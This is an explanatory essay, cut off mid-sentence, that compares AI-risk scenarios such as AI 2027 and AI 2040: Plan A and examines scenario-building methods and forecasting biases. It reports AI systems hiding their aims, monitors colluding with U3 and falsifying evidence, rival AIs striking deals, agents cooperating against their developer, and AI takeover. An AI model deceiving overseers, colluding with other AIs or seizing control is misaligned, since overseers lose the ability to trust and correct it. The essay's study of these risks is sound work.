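Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that *AI 2027* equips only one side with advanced technology. For example, in the race ending, AI has found cures for most diseases by 2029, yet a year later people have no protection against new ones. If technology advances that far, hospitals, computer networks and people's own AI assistants should improve too, and the world should be much harder to attack than it was in 2025.

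The plot of *AI 2027* partly answers Buterin's objection. By 2030 people are surrounded by advanced technology but don't control any of it. Consensus-1 runs the robot economy and has captured governments and the media, so any defence would have to come from the attacker. The objection is stronger for 2027, when other developers still have powerful AI of their own. In July of that year, competing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, but in the race ending they play no part in defending anyone.

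*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story on the AI Futures Project's blog, drops the assumption of a single clear leader. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the story gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. But more rivals help only if some of their AI systems serve people. In the original race ending, China's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. Clymer's story includes AI systems loyal to humans, but officials don't believe their warnings.

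Buterin's argument is more convincing for computer security than for biology. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist writing in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI or Harvard, says in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) that he expects AI to eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Companies neglect security partly because fixing faults takes programmers away from new features, and this matters less as programming becomes cheap. A small hospital could also afford an AI security team that works around the clock. The transition could still be dangerous because attackers may adopt the tools sooner. Barak is less sure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage with biological weapons, and wants to use the time that restrictions on AI models provide to build better vaccines, protective equipment and early detection.

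Barak can't rule out the plot of *AI 2027*. He finds it much more realistic than the plot of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability and more on a series of improving systems inside believable institutions. But he thinks the *AI 2027* plot has become less likely, and that there should be warning signs along the way.

His reason is what he calls "bounded misalignment", meaning that when current models go wrong, the failure relates to the task. A model might satisfy the wording of a request but miss its purpose, or pursue the request so aggressively that it ignores common sense. It doesn't pretend to do the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this remains true, a model that monitors another has no shared secret goal to protect, and developers can catch more failures by adding monitors. This condition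 doesn't hold for Agent-4 or for U3's monitors.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this description fairly well, since the agents were trying to pass their test, not to seize power. Hundreds of them cooperated against their developer's wishes, but they all had the same kind of task, so the attack doesn't show what a separate monitor with a different task would have done.

Barak also replaces the sequence of Agent-1 to Agent-5 with a continuous process in which AI helps to improve AI. He finds it hard to believe that misalignment would stay exactly constant, so it should either grow or shrink, and small changes would compound. After ten generations, misalignment would fall to about a third of its original level if each generation were 10 percent less misaligned than the last, or rise to about 2.6 times that level if each were 10 percent more misaligned. These percentages are only an illustration,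 since nobody can measure misalignment that precisely. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through effort and investment, without new discoveries, but he accepts that this remains to be seen.

### Going badly without a takeover

People can lose control of what AI does even if it has no aims of its own. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the best systems. They range from a plateau in AI's abilities, through corporate dominance and rivalry between states, to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. Each scenario has several possible endings.

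In "The Plateau", companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and people have time to adapt as the technology becomes cheap, widely available and ordinary. This ending, "A Bright Winter", is among the happiest in any of these works, though it results more from the technology's limits than from successful governance.

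If the run succeeds, the result is "Decentralised Mayhem". A competitor, OmniAI, matches FrontierAI's model within four months and publishes the weights, with protections meant to stop anyone retraining it for harmful purposes. Governments decline to intervene, partly because they use open models in public services. In December 2027 a research group breaks the protections. Criminals use the unrestricted copies to attack shops, city governments and logistics networks. The United States, the European Union and China eventually ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but nobody can recall the copies. In this scenario, the last good opportunity for oversight was before publication, when the model still looked safe.

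By contrast, in a second future called "Big AI", fear of open models helps a few American companies dominate. Their AI agents still need human supervision, so no AI escapes human control, but in the ending "Silicon Blackmail" the companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

Barak describes this conflict in general terms. Restricting access to powerful models can prevent misuse but puts more power in fewer hands, while spreading access does the reverse. He therefore prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. Besides misuse and loss of control, he worries about a small group taking over a democracy and about AI shifting the balance of power towards authoritarian states. But if AI turns out badly, he thinks the most likely outcome is a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event or cause explains the result. People would then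 have no obvious moment to object, such as the vote at OpenBrain.

Barak's main remedy is to strengthen those who oversee the government. In the United States, the courts and Congress have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check a government that acts at the speed of AI. He wants the courts, Congress, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models. An AI monitor could read more documents than any human investigator, and its operators could let it see secrets and then erase its memory. He would not rely on an AI's good character to prevent a seizure of power, because a model working on a classified project has too little information about the outside world to recognise one, and because he doesn't want AI to decide when to leak secrets.

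Barak also says that a future controlled by a few unelected people would not be good, even if everyone were well off. By that standard, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a failure that humanity survives.

### A plan for 2040

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their real policy advice would be quite different from the slowdown ending. In July 2026 their group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, developers would slow their research and reveal more about it, and power would spread across more companies and countries. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready.

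A delay of that length needs an agreement among all the countries able to build frontier AI. A company only months ahead could not delay that long alone without losing its lead. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that even Anthropic's six-week delay gained only days.

Each party would also have to know that the others were complying, which is why the plan demands transparency. *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong if verification starts late. In both endings, the United States and China replace their AI chips under international monitoring. In the slowdown ending, the new chips can run only the AI permitted by the treaty, and the countries switch to them in stages so that neither gains by cheating. Inspectors can count chips and confirm which program runs on them, but they can't tell whose interests the program serves, and in the race ending this leads to everyone's death. An agreement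 made while people still understand the systems would depend much less on using AI to check AI.

Critics complain that Plan A leaves its politics underspecified. Countries that are behind have a good reason to accept a plan that spreads power, but the United States and its leading companies would give up the most. President Trump has already rejected the milder slowdown that those companies' chief executives proposed. A sound technical design would not be enough to persuade a government that believes it is winning, as the President does in the race ending.

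The plan's two aims depend on each other. Spreading advanced AI among more developers without an enforceable limit on speed could make matters worse, as extra teams usually do in the race model. Limiting speed without spreading the technology would leave a few people in charge, like OpenBrain's committee. A recommendation can still be useful before anyone is willing to adopt it, because governments sometimes change their minds quickly after a crisis and look for an existing plan. But to use it, they would have to know who gives up what, and in what order.

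### The six works compared

| Work | Where oversight fails | Who could have acted | How fast | Is a good ending shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Staff can't confirm Agent-4's aims, and in the race ending the committee overrules their warning | OpenBrain's leaders, the President and the committee | Nine months from Agent-2 to the vote; extinction in 2030 | Partly: people survive, but a tiny group controls the AI |
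| Clymer | AI monitors protect U3, which then falsifies the evidence | OpenEye before March 2026, or officials who ignored warnings | About two years | No |
| "Take-Off" (Government Office for Science) | Officials dismiss warnings, and people approve what they can't follow | The American partnership; the British officials who use the exercise | Expert-level AI from 2029, with the worst harms possible by 2040 | No, though other scenarios in the set are milder |
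| Özcan and colleagues | It varies; in "Decentralised Mayhem", when OmniAI publishes its model | OmniAI, and governments that declined to restrict open models | From 2025 to 2029 | Yes, "A Bright Winter" |
| Barak | It varies; courts and legislatures may fall behind the executive | Legislators, courts, the press and AI companies | A decade or so; he says not to take 2030 literally | No, but he proposes defences |
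| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The plan is meant to prevent the failure | Governments and AI companies, starting now | Superintelligence only in 2040 | Yes, as a goal |

In *AI 2027*, Clymer's story and "Take-Off", the AI's reasoning becomes unreadable, an insider's warning gets out, and fear of losing a race gives those in charge a reason to carry on. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stories aren't independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen for conversations that inspired his story. "Take-Off" appeared a year after *AI 2027* and shares specific details with it, including companies that pay people to record themselves working at a computer and allies who receive only delayed access.

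The three stories differ over what a leak can achieve. In Clymer's story, part of the public thinks the whistleblower is a conspiracy theorist. The memo in "Take-Off" changes nothing, because the system's deception makes the incident look like a one-off. A leak helps to stop a dangerous system only in the slowdown ending, where it puts enough public pressure on ten people who still have the power to slow the work down and don't yet depend on Agent-5 to tell them whether they should.

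## How is a scenario built?

*AI 2027* and the British government's "Take-Off" describe similar dangers but were built differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forward from the present, without aiming for a particular ending. For "Take-Off", the Government Office for Science first chose end states by combining uncertainties, then worked out how the world might reach each one. In a tabletop exercise, the players create the plot through their decisions. Projects often mix these methods. *AI 2027*, for example, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

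### Writing forward from the present

To write a scenario forward, an author describes the next few months, works out what each important actor would then do, and writes the following period accordingly. Kokotajlo and colleagues began *AI 2027* with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

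This method depends on dates and causes. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, once took part in a workshop where everyone wrote a story about the future of AI. He recalls in the jasmi.news podcast interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that some people wrote a timeline starting in the present, while others described a day in somebody's life in 2035. A description of one day can be vivid, but it leaves out how the world got there, so a reader can't check whether each step follows from the one before.

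Asking what each actor would do can reveal consequences the author had not expected. When he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario and realised in the process that once one company pulls ahead, its competitors gain a reason to demand safety rules. OpenBrain's competitors do this in the later story. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario that grew out of the workshop, he had to decide what chatbots would say when people asked them about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought of this without working through the future year by year.

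A scenario can take months to write. Kokotajlo estimates that the 2021 scenario took him about two months of half-time work, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Real events also led to changes. In an earlier draft, California adopted SB 1047, an AI safety bill that in reality never became law. The published story has no meaningful regulation.

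Choosing the most likely event in each period can produce a story that is probably wrong, as Lifland, one of the co-authors, explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always chooses it will produce a completely calm story. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one extraordinary event within two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent, so the calm story is more likely to be wrong than right.

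Lifland thinks his team probably still included too few extraordinary events. But each particular event is improbable, so adding more would have given critics more to attack.

*AI 2027* came with separate forecasts on topics including computing power, AI systems' goals, the dates of key breakthroughs and the speed of progress after them. Lifland says that these forecasts only partly determined the plot. The team finished most of the computing forecast early and put its numbers straight into the story. For the AI's goals, they wrote down several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalls giving it a probability of only 10 or 20 percent.

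The forecasts of dates and speed came later. They affected the spacing between milestones such as automated coding and superintelligence, but were mostly an explanation of reasoning the team had already used. Postponing the breakthroughs to 2028, or making progress half as fast afterwards, would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team made few changes. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. His estimate had moved later by the time they published, although the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The plot is therefore neither refuted by an error in the timing model nor supported by confidence in it.

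Lifland's team tried for some time to write an ending that goes well for humanity even though making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months. They couldn't find geopolitical conditions that seemed realistic, so humanity still needs luck in the slowdown ending they published. Their failure is some evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange once a race is close, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well a few AI researchers can imagine international politics.

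Writing a scenario forward in time makes it easier to trace causes and find the moment when somebody could have acted differently. Its main weakness is that it covers only one of a great many possible paths, and the exact story is extremely unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo hopes others will write alternatives, but a contest his group held drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

### Combining critical uncertainties

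A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. Planners can cover a wider range of futures by choosing several of these factors and combining their possible outcomes. Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out how the office did this with help from more than 70 experts:

1. The office drew up a list of 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context.
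2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five. For example, a few large companies might control access to AI, or many start-ups and open-source developers might share it.
3. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were varied and interesting.
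4. The office wrote a full story for each of the five, including the events leading up to 2030, and put back the detail it had left out when it reduced each factor to two extremes.

The comparison in the third step is called morphological analysis. It saves work because two outcomes that can't occur together rule out every combination containing both. With five factors that have two possible outcomes each, one impossible pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations.

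Checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations saves more work as the number of factors grows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which published the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, began with 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. Each had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a binding international agreement on AI safety exists. Nine such factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of outcomes to check, and each impossible pair found removes up to 128 combinations.

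The results are only as reliable as the reasons for removing combinations. CFG ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that governments would not otherwise see AI as so urgent. That reasoning now looks doubtful, because by late 2026 President Trump was treating AI as a race with China even though METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had only doubled in speed. But CFG's definition of an arms race also required both governments to have launched very large projects to win it.

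Unclear definitions can cause mistakes as well. CFG excluded futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, America has only a narrow lead over China, and no safety agreement exists. In its list of factors, CFG defines a narrow lead as less than a year, and an American developer with that lead could not also be a year ahead of everyone. But when it explains the exclusion, CFG defines a narrow lead as at least a year. Under that definition the two conditions are compatible, so there is no contradiction to justify excluding these futures.

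Scenario builders leave out some combinations for reasons unrelated to plausibility. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. The first British set deliberately contained no largely favourable future, because the scenarios assume no new British policies and most of the office's experts thought that a good outcome would require some. Readers therefore cannot infer how likely a bad future is from the number of bad futures in such a set.

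In its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept most of the original factors but separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, which made six factors. It scored each one from 1 to 5. The scale is relative, so even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. The scores can be combined in 15,625 ways, and the office used research and expert judgement to develop five contrasting futures from them. It rewrote every scenario with new evidence. To balance the risks with more of the opportunities, it also added "Augmented Growth", in which AI brings an economic boom and people stay involved in most tasks.

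The office still gives no probabilities and says only that they are outside its scope. Its explanation of why it uses scenarios suggests a reason, because it distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation can't resolve. Kahn and Mann made a similar distinction at RAND in the 1950s. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult in practice because the five scenarios overlap and one could turn into another, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. But without them, a minister who can prepare for only two of the five scenarios gets no help in choosing which two.

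CFG also considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to focus on the decisions that lead to each future. After selecting its combinations, it wrote the stories year by year, which added the causes that a list of outcomes leaves out.

Combining uncertainties is a good way to avoid planning for a single expected future, and if the planners publish their reasons, anyone can see which combinations they rejected. However, planners can easily overlook a question that nobody chose as a factor. For example, none of the six British factors is specifically about how much outsiders can see inside AI companies, although a regulator's options depend heavily on it.

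### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, other people supply the reactions that an author working alone would have to imagine. *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team invents up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its hard, soft and cyber power, along with a chart of future AI capabilities.

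*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Teams playing companies often emphasised safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Governments tended to respond slowly, and both they and the public were always catching up with the previous generation of AI. Races often ended with the losing side taking military action to stop the winner from using its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, which they usually did only when governments forced them to.

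Some of these results come from the rules. The game puts its players in a race, and its chart of capabilities leads to AI that transforms society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It therefore can't show whether companies and states would race, or whether the technology would stall. It is more useful as evidence of how people behave once they believe they are racing, though the victory conditions may encourage players to take risks.

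The choice of players matters too. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people are worried about AI. These players understood the subject better than the general public would, but they arrived with expectations about what could go wrong. Of the 35 games played at least partly in person, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. Even American citizens had trouble switching quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so it's hard to know how well anybody played the Chinese leadership.

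The facilitators had even more influence. Three people who had helped create the game ran all 43 sessions and later drew the lessons from them. During play, they had to decide on the spot whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced AI system was. They filled in a record for only 17 of the games. They also regularly exchanged experiences, so their memories are not independent evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. A pattern that all three facilitators noticed may be real, but it could also result from a habit in how they ran the game.

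The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen it. The group chose this moment because they considered it the last one in their story that was anywhere near a robust prediction.

The games then differ in whether the AI follows human intentions or is misaligned. Some governments leave the leading company in charge, and in a few games the conflict becomes a world war. All the games include cyberattacks, and most end with superintelligence. Because the breakthrough and the theft happen before play starts, the game can't show whether earlier regulation or better security would have prevented the crisis.

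Games are especially good at producing ideas that the organisers had missed. While writing their story, Kokotajlo's team stopped at the most turbulent months of 2027 to play several games. In one, the players used advanced AI to design a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then prove to each other that they were keeping a treaty, which made an agreement easier to reach. The president also used the device to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his team had not been thinking about lie detectors before that game. A single game can show that an idea deserves attention, but it can't show how likely the idea is.

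A game can also expose disagreements about basic terms. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each meant by AGI. Those who expected AGI to give its first builder a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. A team that agreed on a definition beforehand would have missed how much the advice depended on it.

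Organisers can make the players more realistic by recruiting people who do similar work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. They already knew how their governments make decisions, though the organisers still had to invent the crisis.

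### Testing a policy with a story

In scenario scrutiny, an author tests a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* considers it a serious warning sign if this proves impossible. The author keeps asking what happens next and whether each actor is doing what best serves its interests. For instance, if a treaty works only because one country ignores an easy chance to cheat, the author has to explain why that country doesn't cheat.

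The group found an inconsistency in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this part of the story, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. It went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, earlier in the story. The discovery also changed which policies the group wanted to pursue in the present. Someone making an abstract argument for a pause doesn't have to specify when the verification technology becomes available, and so could more easily miss the problem.

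Scrutiny can also show that a reasonable policy misses the main danger. Suppose a law makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. This might prevent some reckless product releases, but it would have little influence on OpenBrain's leaders as they decide whether to keep using Agent-4. They fear losing their lead to China within two months, and if the AI took over, nobody would be left to sue them. Liability looks more useful in a story about criminals misusing AI, where the courts still function afterwards. How useful a policy looks therefore depends on which danger the author chooses to write about.

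Asking whether every actor is following its interests can mislead if leaders act on impulse. A reader raised this objection with the AI Futures Project, citing President Trump's tariffs. The group accepts that people sometimes act against their interests but wants the author to state the reason. It also treats a plausible success story as necessary but not sufficient, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. Because an author can become too attached to one imagined future, the group recommends looking for policies that would work in several.

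The most ambitious use of scenario scrutiny so far is *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, which took up most of the group's time for a year. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret the scenario's assumption that nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal. He now thinks it would be more realistic for the United States to introduce serious regulation at home first, which would also make a deal with China more likely.

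The scenario assumes that the American government does what the plan recommends. It can therefore be used to test what would happen if a government adopted the plan, but it gives little evidence of whether one would. A reader of the group's announcement complained that it had overlooked a politically attractive alternative, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Objections like this are a good reason to have other people examine a scenario, since the people who write it can only test the moves they think of.

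### A small worked example

This example is an illustration, and its dates and events are invented. It starts with the three abilities that make up oversight and asks whether outside overseers in the United States will have each of them by the end of 2028:

- **See:** They learn about an internal frontier model within two weeks of a company starting to use it. Otherwise, they learn about it only when the company releases it.
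- **Judge:** While the model is still internal, they can work out for themselves whether it is dangerous. Otherwise, they have to rely on somebody else's answer.
- **Stop:** They have the legal power to halt its internal use. Otherwise, they can only make recommendations.

Two possible answers to each question give eight combinations.

| See | Judge | Stop | Keep or strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep: outside oversight works |
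| Yes | Yes | No | Keep: overseers can give a warning, but the company can ignore it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep: overseers have power over models they do not understand |
| Yes | No | No | Keep: overseers know which models exist and little else |
| No | Yes | Yes | Strike: nobody can judge an internal model without knowing that it exists |
| No | Yes | No | Strike: the same contradiction |
| No | No | Yes | Keep: overseers have power but do not know when to use it |
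| No | No | No | Keep: only the company can oversee its internal models |

A regulator can't judge a model it can't see, which rules out a quarter of the combinations. The seventh row, where a regulator can stop a model but companies don't have to report it, stays in the table. A legislature that gave a regulator this power would probably require reports too, but the European Union's rules come fairly close to this situation, because the European Commission can enforce them but gets no detailed report on a model until it goes on the market.

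The third row is worth developing because it would look like a success for regulation at first. A story written forward from the end of 2026 might go as follows.

| Date | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Congress makes companies register their internal frontier models and lets a new federal office stop their use. A company may keep using a model unless the office proves within 30 days that it is dangerous. | Drafts of the bill cover internal use but leave the office to prove the danger |
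| January 2028 | Companies register new models faster than the office can study them, and each safety file runs to thousands of pages. | The office can't fill its technical jobs |
| June 2028 | To meet its deadlines, the office starts using an AI reviewer that runs on a model from one of the companies it regulates. | The office invites bids for review software without requiring an independent supplier |
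| October 2028 | The AI reviewer finds a new model safe. Two inspectors disagree but can't prove their case within 30 days, so the company keeps using the model. | More and more deadlines pass without a decision by a person |
| March 2029 | Outside researchers discover that the model has been hiding serious faults. The office orders the company to stop using it, but it has already helped to train its successor. | Independent researchers repeat a company's safety tests and get different results |

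Every actor has an understandable reason for what it does. The companies want to use their models quickly, the office wants to meet its deadlines, and the inspectors can't prove what they suspect. The June step may be the weakest, since the office could hire independent evaluators instead of relying on an AI reviewer. But it would have to find them quickly, and they would face the same 30-day limit.

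The story also depends on a rule missing from the list of combinations, for what happens when the overseers can't decide. If the law banned internal use until the office approved it, the inspectors' doubts would keep the model switched off in October. Companies would then press the office to approve models it didn't understand. A second version of the exercise could make this rule one of its uncertainties, and scenario scrutiny could test whether the office would resist that pressure while a Chinese competitor was catching up.

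## Does detail make a scenario more or less believable?

The invented story of the federal AI office has five steps, and their details help readers believe it. An office that lets an AI reviewer judge AI models sounds much less odd once readers know about its 30-day deadlines and unfilled jobs. Yet every detail also makes the story less probable, because it adds one more thing that has to be true.

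This follows from a basic rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance of B if A happens. That chance can't be greater than 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. For the same reason, they can't be more probable than B alone. Someone who judges the combination more probable than one of its parts commits the conjunction fallacy.

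### Floods, Poland and the price of oil

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people make this mistake about future events. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely several events were to happen in 1983. Some students judged an outcome alone, while others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. That July, they repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

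| Who answered | Outcome | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for the outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

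The estimates are geometric means, a type of average that is less sensitive to very high answers. In all three cases, the version with the cause got the higher estimate, although it describes only one way the outcome could happen. The forecasters thought an invasion and a diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason.

Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break had no reason to think the question excluded an invasion, and therefore such a misreading can't explain their answers.

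Detail seems to make a scenario more believable largely by supplying a plausible cause. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 percent when an equally detailed version gave the heart attack to one man and the age to another, unrelated man, so that one detail no longer explained the other.

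Some psychologists object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and that people may take it to mean something like "believable". To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between bets on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63 percent preferred to bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red-green over the same sequence without the final green, and the ambiguity of "probable" can't explain that choice, since the longer sequence can appear only if the shorter one does. But they also found that far fewer people make this error when a question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities, so the way someone asks about a scenario affects how people judge it.

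The two estimates for the flood can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Students who read only about a flood may have guessed too low because they forgot about earthquakes, and the detailed version would have reminded them. A scenario can correct an estimate in this way, provided the reader raises the estimate for the outcome as a whole and doesn't give all the extra probability to one story.

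### Imagining an event

People may also come to expect an event just because they have pictured it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some of the students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses.

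Later experiments found similar effects for events in people's own lives. Szpunar and Schacter's *Get Real* (2013) describes studies in which people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease, and then thought such events more likely to happen to them. However, Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds found that imagining a disease made it seem more likely if it was easy to picture, but less likely if it was hard to picture. This suggests that a confusing scenario could make its outcome less believable than no scenario at all.

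Szpunar and Schacter ran their own experiment on repetition. They asked 30 students to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. For each combination, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral event that might happen to them within five years. The next day, the students imagined half of the events three more times, then went through the whole set again and rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

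Students rated the plausibility of negative events they had imagined four times that day at 2.77 on average, compared with 2.27 for those imagined once. For positive events the averages were 2.81 and 2.47, and for neutral events they hardly differed. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in detail, ease and emotional arousal, although the researchers had told them not to add details. Szpunar and Schacter warn that these links are only correlations.

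Catastrophe stories are emotional, and people who work on AI risk go over these stories many times, so some of these people may have become more confident without learning anything new. But repeatedly imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, divided 187 students among four tasks. One group repeatedly imagined achieving its most important personal goals, and another imagined unrelated happy events. Neither group came to think its goals were more likely. People have probably thought about their own goals many times, so imagining them again may add little. Most readers of an AI scenario have thought far less about its events, so the earlier results are more relevant to them, although none of these experiments used a story about AI.

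### When the probabilities add up to 158 percent

Planners often use several scenarios to avoid becoming too attached to one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this approach on experts in politics and economics as part of a project that lasted almost 20 years. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the project, reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, yet their forecasts were barely better than giving each of three outcomes the same probability. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and were wary of grand theories, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

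Tetlock asked his experts to work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent.

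Tetlock's explanation is that vivid details draw attention away from the alternatives. An expert may first think of Canada's break-up as a vague possibility, then imagine Quebec leaving, the Atlantic provinces trying to stay with Ontario, and Alberta turning towards the United States. Each story seems to deserve some probability of its own, and the expert finds it hard to remember how much they have already assigned to other outcomes.

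Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, so an estimate of 40 percent would become about 25 percent. That would make the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Tetlock's experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. The error was largest among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs did better here because they dismissed the strange possibilities, which did not usually help them.

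These results should worry anyone who has to estimate how likely each scenario is after reading a set such as the British government's five AI futures, which come without probabilities. One precaution is to assign probabilities to a list of outcomes that can't overlap, including "something else", and check that they still add up to 100 percent after reading. Tetlock's result doesn't rule out that scenarios help people notice what might happen, which is a different task from estimating how likely it is.

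### Five steps and eight routes

A little arithmetic shows how much a story's length can matter. Suppose that each step of the federal office story has a 70 percent chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The figures here are invented. The chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent. A reader could reasonably agree with every step and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

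But suppose the reader mainly wants to know whether a dangerous model could get past regulators. This could also happen because a company hides the model, a court blocks the office from acting, or a foreign developer publishes the model's weights. If there are eight such routes, each with a 3 percent chance, and they are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

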